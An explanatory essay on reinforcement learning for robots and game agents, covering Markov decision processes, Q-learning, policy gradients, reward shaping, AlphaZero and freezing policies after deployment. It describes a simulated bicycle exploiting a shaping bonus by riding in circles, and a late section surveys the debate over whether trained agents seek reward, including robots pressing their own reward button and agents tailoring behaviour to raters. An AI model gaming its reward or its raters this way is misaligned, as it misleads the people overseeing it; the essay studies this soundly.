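# Training robots and game-playing agents by reward, and freezing them after deployment

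## Agents, rewards and parameters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without anyone showing it the right move. The program tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, for each result. Training makes the actions that scored well more likely. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon and Go against champions, robots that fold laundry, and controllers that steer balloons through the stratosphere. Developers trained most of these systems and then froze them before deployment, so their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer changed.

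Freezing an agent after deployment is slightly odd, since reinforcement learning is meant for learning from experience. There are good reasons to do it and real costs, and weighing them takes a few terms, most of which come from the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). Sutton and Barto treat the subject as both a problem and a family of solutions. In the book's *Introduction*, they name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two features that set it apart. Delayed reward is the harder of the two, because an action can help or do harm long after the agent takes it.

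### The loop of observation, action and reward

A robot arm, for example, might have to pick up a metal part and put it in a box. Many times a second, its control program receives an observation, which consists of the angle and speed of each joint and perhaps a camera image. The program then chooses an action, such as a voltage for each motor. The arm moves, and the program receives a reward and a new observation, which it uses to choose the next action. The program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment.

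Sutton and Barto use nearly this example in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Their robot arm earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, and loses a little reward on each step in which it moves jerkily. Observations and actions can be long lists of numbers, but the reward is always a single number, and it is the only description of the goal that training uses.

Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment. The environment therefore includes the robot's own motors, linkages and sensors, as well as the calculation of the reward. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, point out that an industrial arm's joints wear and its accuracy drifts even when it repeats one task. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, this wear is a change in the environment, while the frozen agent stays the same.

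### Policies and parameters

A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in situation $s$. The policy for a very small task could be a table with one row per situation, but for something like a real robot arm it is a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. These weights are the parameters. They determine what the network computes, and training adjusts them by rules that the next section explains.

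Behdin and colleagues describe a toy network with one input, one output and 32 units between them, whose behaviour depends on 64 numbers, its parameters. Each setting of the parameters is a different policy, and learning is a search through the possible settings. Large robot policies today have billions of parameters, but the same description applies. Freezing a policy means stopping the search and keeping one setting, though the policy can still behave differently from one moment to the next.

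### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process. It has five ingredients:

- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, the situations that can arise (the part is on the table, the part is in the gripper);
- a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ (close the gripper, move to the box);
- transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
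- a reward function $r(s, a)$, the reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Suppose the arm receives a reward of 1 when the part lands in the box and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The return is 1 if the part lands on the next step, and $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, if it takes five steps. Discounting therefore favors finishing sooner, even though the reward itself doesn't depend on speed.

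An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting position to success or failure. Someone or something then resets the scene for the next attempt. Many real tasks have no natural end. The balloons of Loon, a project that provided internet access from the stratosphere, typically stayed up for hundreds of days (Candido, 2020, *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In such tasks, the discount factor also keeps the total reward finite. With discounting, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

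A value function gives the return to expect from a given state if the agent goes on following its policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

A small calculation shows why this is useful. Say the arm's grasp succeeds 80% of the time, and that once it holds the part it gets it into the box 95% of the time and otherwise drops it back on the table. With the same reward and discount factor as before,

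$$v(\text{held}) = 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 \times v(\text{table})$$

$$v(\text{table}) = 0.9 \times [\,0.8 \times v(\text{held}) + 0.2 \times v(\text{table})\,]$$

The solution is about 0.99 for a held part and 0.87 for a part on the table. The agent has earned no reward in either state, but the value rises when it picks up the part, so training can credit a good grasp before the part reaches the box. Both lines are instances of the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. In practice nobody knows the probabilities, so the agent has to estimate values from experience. The action-value function $q_\pi(s, a)$ gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards.

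Some agents choose actions directly from their value estimates. TD-Gammon, the backgammon program described in Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), used one network to score every legal move and then played the move with the best expected outcome. Other agents use separate networks to estimate value and choose actions. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that holds hot plasma in magnetic fields for fusion research. They used a large network to estimate value and a small, fast one as the policy. The value network was needed only for training, so only the policy network ran on the machine.

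The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, what happens next does not depend on the earlier past. Real machines seldom satisfy it. A camera cannot see a part that the gripper is hiding, and Loon's balloons could measure the wind only where they were and where they had just been. Roboticists often make the assumption anyway because it simplifies the mathematics. Alternatively, the agent can use its history. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a function from all its past actions and observations to the probabilities of its next action.

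### Agents that act rather than write

The model so far allows any kind of action, including a chatbot's next word. The agents of interest here are non-language agents, whose output is a move, a torque or an allocation. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*), produced moves. Degrave and colleagues' controller sent voltage commands to 19 magnetic coils, the same kind of output as a torque command to a joint. Behdin and colleagues give an example of allocation at the ride-hailing company Lyft, where an agent decides which driver goes to which passenger. They also discuss Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers. Its developers train it by reward, but it is outside the definition because its output is text.

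Vision-language-action models are a borderline case because they control robots but also work with words. They take camera images and an instruction in words, and output movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one, built by the company Physical Intelligence, that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles cardboard boxes. Its input is a request such as "make me an espresso", together with pictures from three cameras and the positions of the joints and grippers. Its output is a stream of joint angles and gripper commands, 50 a second. The model also writes a short phrase for the next sub-task, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and its movements depend on that phrase.

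The reward is what settles the matter. After each episode a person labels it a success or a failure, and the reward at step $t$ follows from the label, with $T$ as the last step:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the task succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the task failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. Amin and colleagues use no discount factor, so the return from any point in a successful episode is minus the number of steps still to go, and failure lowers the return far more than slowness does. The reward does not depend on the model's phrasing. During training the model also receives a marker for whether a movement did better than a set threshold. The marker comes after the sub-task phrase and before the movement, so it affects only the movements. A model of this kind therefore counts as a non-language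 agent, although reward did not create most of its skill. The model started from a network that others had trained on images and text, and it learned from tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations before any practice of its own.

### Three life cycles

Once a policy works well enough, its developers deploy it, which means putting it to work in the setting they made it for. The parameters can then follow any of three patterns, and the arm can illustrate each.

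In the first, train and freeze, engineers train the arm's policy, test it, install it and leave its parameters unchanged, however many parts the arm places. This has been the norm. Behdin and colleagues list TD-Gammon, AlphaGo, stratospheric balloons and tokamak control among the systems that were trained extensively beforehand and held fixed in use. They want the field to abandon the practice, which gives them some motive to present it as universal, but the builders' own accounts support their claim for the two physical systems. Degrave and colleagues ran their tokamak experiments with no further tuning of the network's weights after training, and Candido writes that in flight Loon's balloon system had only to run the finished network, minute by minute. The evidence for the two game programs is less direct. Tesauro describes TD-Gammon's "extensive off-line training" and matches that numbered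 versions played against experts, but does not explicitly say that the weights stayed fixed during play.

How long a system has to stay frozen also matters, because the world can drift away from the simulator. In their first demonstration, Degrave and colleagues measured accuracy over nine tenths of a second, which leaves little time for drift, but a robot arm on a production line might run for years.

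The second pattern is batch retraining. The installed policy stays fixed while it works, but the engineers keep records, train a new version away from the job, test it and swap it in. Amin and colleagues' method follows this pattern. They run the robot on a task and collect its attempts, along with corrections from a human operator who sometimes takes over. Then they retrain the value function and the policy on all the data for that task so far, and they can repeat the cycle. Each round starts from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest version, because they found that this helped to avoid drift over several rounds. A single round often brought a large improvement. Loon also issued its learned controllers as separate releases, each named after a pasta. Cannelloni7 flew over Peru in July 2019, and a later revision, perciatelli44, spent 39 days over the Pacific.

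In the third pattern, continual learning, the arm's parameters keep changing while it packs boxes, so each success or dropped part can alter its next attempt. Lyft's driver-matching system worked this way from 2021, updating its value estimates from the outcomes of matches as they came in. Abel and colleagues treat any agent as if it were searching through a set of simpler policies, switching between them as experience arrives. They define a continual learner as an agent that never settles permanently on one of those policies. Behdin and colleagues apply this definition to neural networks, where an agent stops learning if the adjustments to its parameters shrink to zero and otherwise keeps searching. Permanence is too strict a test for a machine with a finite working life, and it is enough to ask whether the parameters keep changing during deployment.

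The line between batch retraining and continual learning is not sharp. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that regular retraining is also a way of adapting indefinitely, and they distinguish the two by whether the engineers or the agent decides when to update. For a robot arm that works next to people, a more practical difference is that someone can test batch-retrained parameters before the arm uses them, while a continual learner acts on its new parameters immediately unless its designers build in a check.

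## How reward changes what an agent does

Batch retraining and continual learning both need a rule for turning rewards into new parameters. Today's rules derive from experiments on animals. Comparing agents with animals explains a good deal about what reward does to an agent, though the comparison fails in some instructive ways.

### Conditioning in animals

At the end of the nineteenth century, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by working a catch. The cats scrambled about until they hit on the right movement, and over repeated trials they got out faster. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) explained this learning with the law of effect. When satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and is more likely to recur there. Discomfort weakens the connection, and stronger satisfaction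 or discomfort changes it more. Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour, as a state that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to keep, so the law doesn't require the cat to understand the catch or to expect anything from it.

Thorndike started from the premise that if an animal responds differently to the same situation on two occasions, the animal must have changed. The change can be lasting, as in learning, or temporary, as in hunger and fatigue. Freezing an agent rules out learning as the cause, but temporary changes are still possible.

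B. F. Skinner, a later American psychologist, worked with rats and pigeons in boxes where pressing a lever or pecking a disc delivered food. Much of this work concerned schedules of reinforcement, the rules that decide which responses earn a reward. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 review of conditioning and its use in teaching, contrasts two of them. If every response earns a reward, animals learn quickly, but their responses also fade quickly once the rewards end, which psychologists call extinction. On a variable-ratio schedule, the reward comes after an unpredictable number of responses, as on a slot machine, and animals respond faster and persist much longer without reward. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes one explanation for this persistence, which is that an animal used to occasional rewards needs many unrewarded responses to detect the change.

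In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put a number on what an animal learns from a single trial. Navarro, in *RW1972*, writes their rule for any number of cues and outcomes. For one cue, such as a light, and one outcome, such as food, it comes down to

$$\Delta v = \alpha \beta\,(\lambda - e)$$

Here $v$ is the strength of the association between the light and the food, and $\Delta v$ is its change on this trial. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both between 0 and 1, set how readily the animal learns about this cue and this outcome. $\lambda$ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, or zero if no food comes. The animal's expectation, $e$, is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. Learning therefore depends on surprise, the gap between what came and what the animal expected.

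The rule explains an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then plays a sound along with the light and keeps giving food afterward, but the rat learns nothing about the sound. In the equation, the light alone already brings $e$ up to $\lambda$, so the food is no longer a surprise and causes no learning about the sound.

The rule does worse on extinction. With $\lambda$ at zero, each trial without food shrinks $v$ until the association is gone. *The computational nature of memory modification* reports wide agreement that this is wrong, because responses that seemed extinct return after a wait, after the animal gets free food, or after it goes back to the place where it first learned. Because old responses return in their old surroundings, *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* concludes that at least part of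 extinction is learning to withhold a response in a particular context. The rule also gets the effect of Skinner's schedules backwards. A cue followed by food only half the time ends up with a lower $v$ than a reliable cue, so its effect should fade sooner, but in animals it lasts longer.

### The temporal-difference error

Rescorla and Wagner's rule makes one comparison per trial, after the outcome. That is of little use to a robot arm that takes hundreds of actions before a part lands in the box. The temporal-difference error makes a comparison at every step, by using the agent's own next prediction as a stand-in for the rewards still to come:

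$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

$V(S_t)$ is the agent's current estimate of the value of the state it is in at time $t$. $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V(S_{t+1})$ is the estimated value of the next state. If $\delta_t$ is positive, the step went better than the estimate implied. The agent then corrects the estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error, the learning rate:

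$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

In the previous section, the robot arm had a value of about 0.87 with the part on the table and 0.99 with the part in its gripper, at a discount factor of 0.9. A successful grasp earns no reward, but its error is $0.9 \times 0.99 - 0.87$, or about $+0.02$. A failed grasp leaves the part on the table and gives an error of about $-0.09$. The arm succeeds four times in five, so the errors average out to zero and the values stay the same. If the gripper wore down and failed more often, the average error would turn negative and the values would fall.

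Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that neurons in the midbrain compute something very close to $\delta_t$. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that other brain areas use in learning and choosing. In the experiments they describe, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing dropped below its resting rate at exactly the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

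The equation gives the same pattern. Before training, the juice is unexpected, so the error is positive when it arrives. After training, the positive error comes at the light, which is unexpected and raises the prediction of juice. The juice itself then produces no error because it was predicted, and if it doesn't arrive, the error is negative. Schultz and colleagues trained a simple model on a cue that came 20 time steps before a reward, and its error signal shifted over training as the neurons' firing had.

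The match is close, but the model needs a separate adjustable weight for each moment after the light, and Schultz and colleagues say that almost nothing was known about how a brain would keep track of time like this. The neurons also fire at new stimuli for the first few presentations, whether or not a reward follows. Rats given drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food, which suggests that the signal helps to cause learning. The return of extinguished habits is a reason to doubt that all animal learning works by prediction error.

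### Q-learning in a two-step corridor

State values don't tell an agent what to do unless it can also predict where each action leads. Q-learning, which the British researcher Chris Watkins devised in 1989, avoids the problem by learning a value for each action in each state. After taking action $A_t$ in state $S_t$, the agent updates its estimate $Q$:

$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) - Q(S_t, A_t)\,]$$

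The part in square brackets is again a temporal-difference error. The term $\max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a)$ is the value of the best action in the next state, according to the current estimates.

Suppose an agent moves through a corridor with two positions, A and B, and a goal at the right-hand end. Going right from A leads to B, and going right from B leads to the goal, which gives a reward of 1. At either position the agent can also stop, which ends the episode with no reward, so the value of stopping stays at 0. All value estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. In each of the first three episodes, the agent happens to go right both times.

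In the first episode, the step from A earns nothing and leads to B, where every action has a value of 0, so "right" at A stays at 0. The step from B earns 1, so the error is 1, and adding half of it raises "right" at B to 0.5. In the second episode, the step from A leads to the same state, where "right" is now worth 0.5, so "right" at A becomes $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. The error at B is now 0.5, and the value there rises to 0.75. After the third episode, the two values are 0.45 and 0.875. With more practice, they would approach 0.9 and 1.

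Now take the reward away and let the agent walk the corridor three more times.

| Episode | Reward at the goal | "Right" at A | "Right" at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.619 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.506 | 0.219 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.352 | 0.109 |

The value at B halves in each unrewarded episode. The value at A rises in the first one, because the agent updates it before reaching the goal, using an estimate for B that is already out of date. The effect of removing the reward spreads back through the corridor one step per episode, as the effect of introducing it did.

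How soon the habit itself fades depends on how the agent turns values into choices. An agent that always took the action with the higher value would go on walking right, since even a tiny positive number is more than 0. Many agents choose at random instead, with odds that depend on the difference in value. One common rule is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(\text{right}) - Q(\text{stop}))/\tau}}$$

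where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. With $\tau$ at 0.2, the agent after episode 3 goes right 90% of the time at A and 99% at B, so it walks the whole corridor in 89% of attempts. After episode 6 that figure is 54%, and with further unrewarded practice it falls toward 25%, the result of two coin flips.

If the engineers had frozen a copy of the agent after episode 3, the copy's values would have stayed at 0.45 and 0.875, and it would still walk to the empty goal in 89% of attempts, however many times it ran. Freezing is equivalent to setting $\alpha$ to zero, so the errors stay just as large but no longer change the values. If the missing reward came from a broken sensor and the goal was still worth reaching, the frozen copy would be better than the agent that kept learning.

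### Changing the policy directly

Q-learning changes estimates, and the behaviour follows from them. Policy-gradient methods skip the estimates and adjust the policy's parameters so that actions with good results become more likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the full set of parameters, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $G_t$ is the return from time $t$ on. $\pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$ is the policy's probability of choosing the action the agent took. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how much the logarithm of that probability would change with a small increase in each parameter. The baseline $b$ is the return the agent would normally get, often an estimate from a value network. A return above the baseline moves the parameters in the direction that makes the action more likely, and a return below it moves them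 in the opposite direction.

A simple policy has two actions and one parameter for each, and the probability of an action is $e^{\theta_i}$ divided by the sum of both exponentials. With both parameters at 0, each action has a probability of 0.5. The agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1, with a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1. The gradient of that action's log-probability is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for its own parameter and $-0.5$ for the other. Multiplying the gradient by the reward's excess over the baseline, 0.5, moves the parameters to $0.25$ and $-0.25$. The probability of the first action rises to $1/(1 + e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.62. With a reward of 0, it would have dropped to about 0.38.

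Without the baseline, the same reward would have raised the probability to 0.73, and a reward of 0 would have changed nothing. The baseline matters most when every action earns about the same reward. Suppose both actions always earn 1. Without a baseline, whichever action the agent happens to try first becomes more likely although it is no better, so the policy shifts by chance. A baseline of 1 prevents this by making every update zero. As long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action, subtracting it removes noise without changing the average direction of the updates, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the baseline's contributions therefore cancel on average.

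### Credit assignment and exploration

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many earlier actions deserve credit for a reward. Thorndike, who saw its effects in animals, imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. The cat would learn fastest in the box with the shortest delay and would almost certainly never form the habit in the one with the longest.

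Q-learning handles delayed reward by passing value back from state to state, which is reliable but can be slow. In a corridor of 20 steps, the simple version above would need 20 successful episodes before the first position had any value. A policy gradient credits the whole return to every action that came before it, so the first step gets credit after one success. Useless and harmful actions in that episode also get credit, and it takes many episodes for the useful ones to stand out. Practical systems often combine the two methods, using a value network to evaluate each action sooner.

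Neither method can credit an action that the agent never takes. In the two-step corridor, an agent that broke ties by stopping would never find the reward, and its estimates would stay at 0. Agents therefore need to explore by sometimes taking actions that do not look best. The simplest way is to act at random in a small fraction of steps. Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to approach the true values of the best policy only if its learning rate shrinks in the right way and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which on a real robot would include actions that break the machine.

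Random exploration also quickly stops working as tasks get longer. An agent in the 20-step corridor that chose between "right" and "stop" by coin flip would reach the goal about once in a million attempts. This is why designers are tempted to give the agent some reward before it reaches the goal.

### Added rewards and the circling bicycle

Engineers call adding such extra rewards "reward shaping". Jeon, Heim and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that designing and tuning rewards is often the main difficulty in getting reinforcement learning to work. Shaping can greatly speed up learning, but if done carelessly it can conflict with the behaviour the engineers want.

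Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this with a simulated bicycle that had to learn to balance and then to ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 meters' radius around the starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal. (The cover of Sutton and Barto's textbook is based on the paths of a simulated bicycle that Randløv trained.)

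Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with an example in which every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back then give a total reward of $(3 - 1) - 1 = 1$. Without discounting, a bicycle that goes back and forth long enough collects more reward than it could by riding straight to the goal.

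A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, add the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For any $\Phi$, the best policy with the added reward is also the best policy without it. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential, but loses the same amount if it returns. In Klassen's example, the backward move now carries an extra penalty of 3, so moving forward and back totals $-2$, as it did without the bonus.

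The proof is short. Add up the shaping rewards along any path, discounting as usual. The $\gamma\Phi(s')$ from each step cancels the $-\Phi(s)$ from the next, and all that remains is $-\Phi$ of the starting state. (In tasks without discounting, the final state must have a potential of zero.) The action values therefore change by

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s, a) = Q_{\text{original}}(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the actions keep their ranking. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, not just the best one, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original task. The most helpful potential would be the true value of each state, because the agent could then tell immediately whether a step was good. These values are unknown at the start, but a rough estimate helps. In one test on a grid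 where moves succeed 80% of the time, the number of steps left was estimated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential was the negative of that estimate.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task with the same states and actions. A bonus that isn't based on a potential can still be harmless in a particular task, but the engineer would have to check. The bicycle's bonuses for approaching the goal lacked this form because they did not cancel around a closed loop, as the gains and losses of a potential always do.

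The theorem applies only to the best policy. An agent that stops learning early or explores too little can learn different habits under two rewards that share the same best policy, and it keeps those habits when frozen. A bicycle-riding agent frozen after the first experiments would keep circling even though it no longer received a bonus.

### What happens when the outcome loses its worth

Extinction removes the outcome. Outcome devaluation, another test psychologists use, keeps the outcome but makes the animal stop wanting it. This test is a good check on whether an animal acts from habit or because of what it expects to get.

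In an experiment that Sutton and Barto recount, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected some with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. When they returned the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, the rats that had been sick pressed it less than the others from the start. Pressing had never brought them a pellet they disliked, so the law of effect alone cannot explain the change. The rats must have combined two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

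Adams later found that practice can remove this ability. Once the rats no longer wanted the pellets, those that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed much less, while those that had made 500 kept pressing.

The Q-learner in the corridor behaves like the overtrained rats from the first episode. Its entry for B is 0.875, with no record of what lies at the end of the corridor. If the goal stopped being worth reaching, the entry would stay at 0.875 until the agent had walked there and received less reward. In a frozen copy, it would never change. The same is true of a network trained by policy gradient if nothing in its input indicates that the outcome has changed.

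A model-based agent has learned where its actions lead and can use this to plan. It might store that "right" leads from A to B and from B to the goal, and separately that the goal is worth 1. If someone changes the 1 to 0, the agent can work out, before it takes a step, that "right" is now worth nothing at A or B.

Whether a frozen agent can respond to a devalued goal also depends on how it plans. In a lecture, Machado distinguishes backward planning, which uses a model to generate extra experience and improve the value estimates, from forward planning, which looks ahead from the current state to pick the next action. Dyna-Q, a backward-planning method from 1990, runs Q-learning updates on transitions generated by its model. It can respond to a devalued goal only by changing its value estimates, so it can't respond once they are frozen. A forward planner can respond with all its parameters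 frozen, provided it receives the goal's new worth as an input. If the goal's worth is stored in the frozen parameters, the planner will keep pursuing the goal even after people no longer want it.

### Do trained agents seek reward?

Textbooks usually describe a reinforcement-learning agent as maximizing its reward. This could mean that training tends to produce policies that earn a lot of reward, or that the trained agent seeks reward the way a hungry rat seeks food.

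In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay that AI safety researchers debated at length, Turner rejects the second reading. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Such a trash-collecting robot would leave the trash and press its own reward button if it could. Turner expects that training will not normally produce such agents, though a later note limits this claim to model-free policy-gradient methods.

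The argument rests on reward strengthening whatever computations led to the action. When a robot in training is rewarded for putting trash in a can, the computations that grow stronger are about trash. Reward could strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot already had them. Turner compares this with a robot that works in a room with blue walls. Nobody expects it to end up caring about blue walls, although they were present at every reward.

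Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that earn reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is always the only red object, agents that head for red objects earn just as much reward. Convergence guarantees do not support the objection either, because they require the agent to try everything. An algorithm that met their conditions would force a person to try every drug, and real agents do not explore like that.

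Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, disputed this in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that an agent that understands its situation well will tend to score higher by choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should favor the first strategy over time. The two strategies would score the same only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that when people give the rewards, there are always small mismatches, because an agent can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like.

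Steve Byrnes took a position between them. In an agent's first few successes in training, completing the task and getting the reward go together, so the agent might come to want either or both. If it comes to want the task early and becomes capable enough to steer its own experience, it may avoid situations that would teach it to want the reward instead. Byrnes would weaken the claim that agents won't seek reward to say that they won't necessarily seek it, which seems right. Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't establish how often reward-seeking will arise. That depends on how much the agent can understand and how far the reward departs from the task.

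Whether an agent optimizes for reward also depends on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on a discussion forum, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern's view that a broad range of methods do optimize for it. Gwern's main example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that searches through possible continuations before each move. With enough search, errors in its network's judgments no longer affect the choice of move, which depends only on who wins, the only thing that was rewarded. Such programs will give up territory when they are ahead if that makes the win safer. Turner replied that in practice most of the strength comes from the network's learned judgments, which reflect what went with reward in the past. That is a fair description of a short search, but it becomes less accurate the longer the program searches.

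A frozen agent that receives no reward at all is a less confusing case. The copy in the corridor walks to the empty goal, and its two stored numbers fully explain why. A reward would have no effect if one came, because reward acts on such an agent only through updates, which have stopped. The same is true of Degrave and colleagues' tokamak controller, since the network that ran on the machine did not take reward as an input. Turner's description is accurate for agents like these. They carry the dispositions that reward strengthened, and calling them reward-seekers does not help predict what they will do.

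Freezing a more capable agent does not settle whether it pursues reward. The frozen policy could contain a computation that predicts what its trainers would have rewarded and acts on the prediction, which is the kind of policy Christiano expects training to select. Switching off the reward would leave its behaviour unchanged, just as it does for the corridor walker. A test would have to put the frozen agent in a situation where pursuing the task and pursuing the reward require different actions, and see which it pursues. A small controller probably contains no such computation. It is harder to be sure about a robot policy built on a network trained on a large part of the internet, because such a network has a concept of reward before its first trial. Turner's essay left that case open, and Turner has since accepted that having the concept beforehand makes reward-seeking easier to reinforce.

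## The same method in games and in robots

The update rules of reinforcement learning need only a situation, an action and a reward, so they can train a chess program or a robot arm. The two differ mainly in how they get experience. A chess program can play millions of games in a day under the same rules it will face later, while a robot arm is a single machine that moves in real time and can break. Much of what is specific to robotics is meant to work around these limits.

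### Self-play and AlphaZero

An agent learning a two-player game needs an opponent of roughly its own strength. If it played only champions, it would lose every game and receive the same reward whatever it did. In self-play, the agent plays copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the early 1990s.

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in full in 2018, combines self-play with search. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi separately, starting each time from the rules and a network with random weights. The network takes a position and produces a probability $p(a)$ for each legal move $a$, along with a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that predicts the result.

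Before each move, AlphaZero uses the network to guide a search. During training it explored 800 lines of play per move. Each line starts at the current position and, at every position it passes through, follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average outcome of the earlier lines through move $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of those lines, $N$ is the total for all moves in the position, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favors moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favors moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search adds the evaluation to the averages of all the moves that led there.

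Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60% and a quiet defensive move 10%. The search follows the capture a few moves further, finds that it loses a piece, and explores other moves more. Of the 800 lines it searches, 160 go through the capture and 560 through the quiet move. AlphaZero then picks its move at random in proportion to these counts, so it plays the quiet move 70% of the time.

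At the end of the game, AlphaZero has a record of the search counts for every position and knows the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a m(a) \ln p(a)$$

where $m(a)$ is the share of the search's lines that went through move $a$. (A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large.) The first part pulls the prediction toward the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities toward the search's shares, so the capture drops from 60% toward 20%. The next time a similar position comes up, the network suggests the quiet move immediately and the search can spend its effort looking deeper. The better search gives the network better moves to imitate, and the cycle repeats.

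A policy gradient uses the reward to adjust the probabilities of actions directly, while AlphaZero uses it indirectly. AlphaZero's network learns from the results of games to predict who will win, these predictions guide a search for good moves, and the network learns to imitate the search's choices. To learn chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours on 5,000 specialized chips. The finished program then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

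All this requires a perfect copy of the game, because a line of play explored in the search is only informative if the pieces move the same way in the match. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the program still searches before each move in a match.

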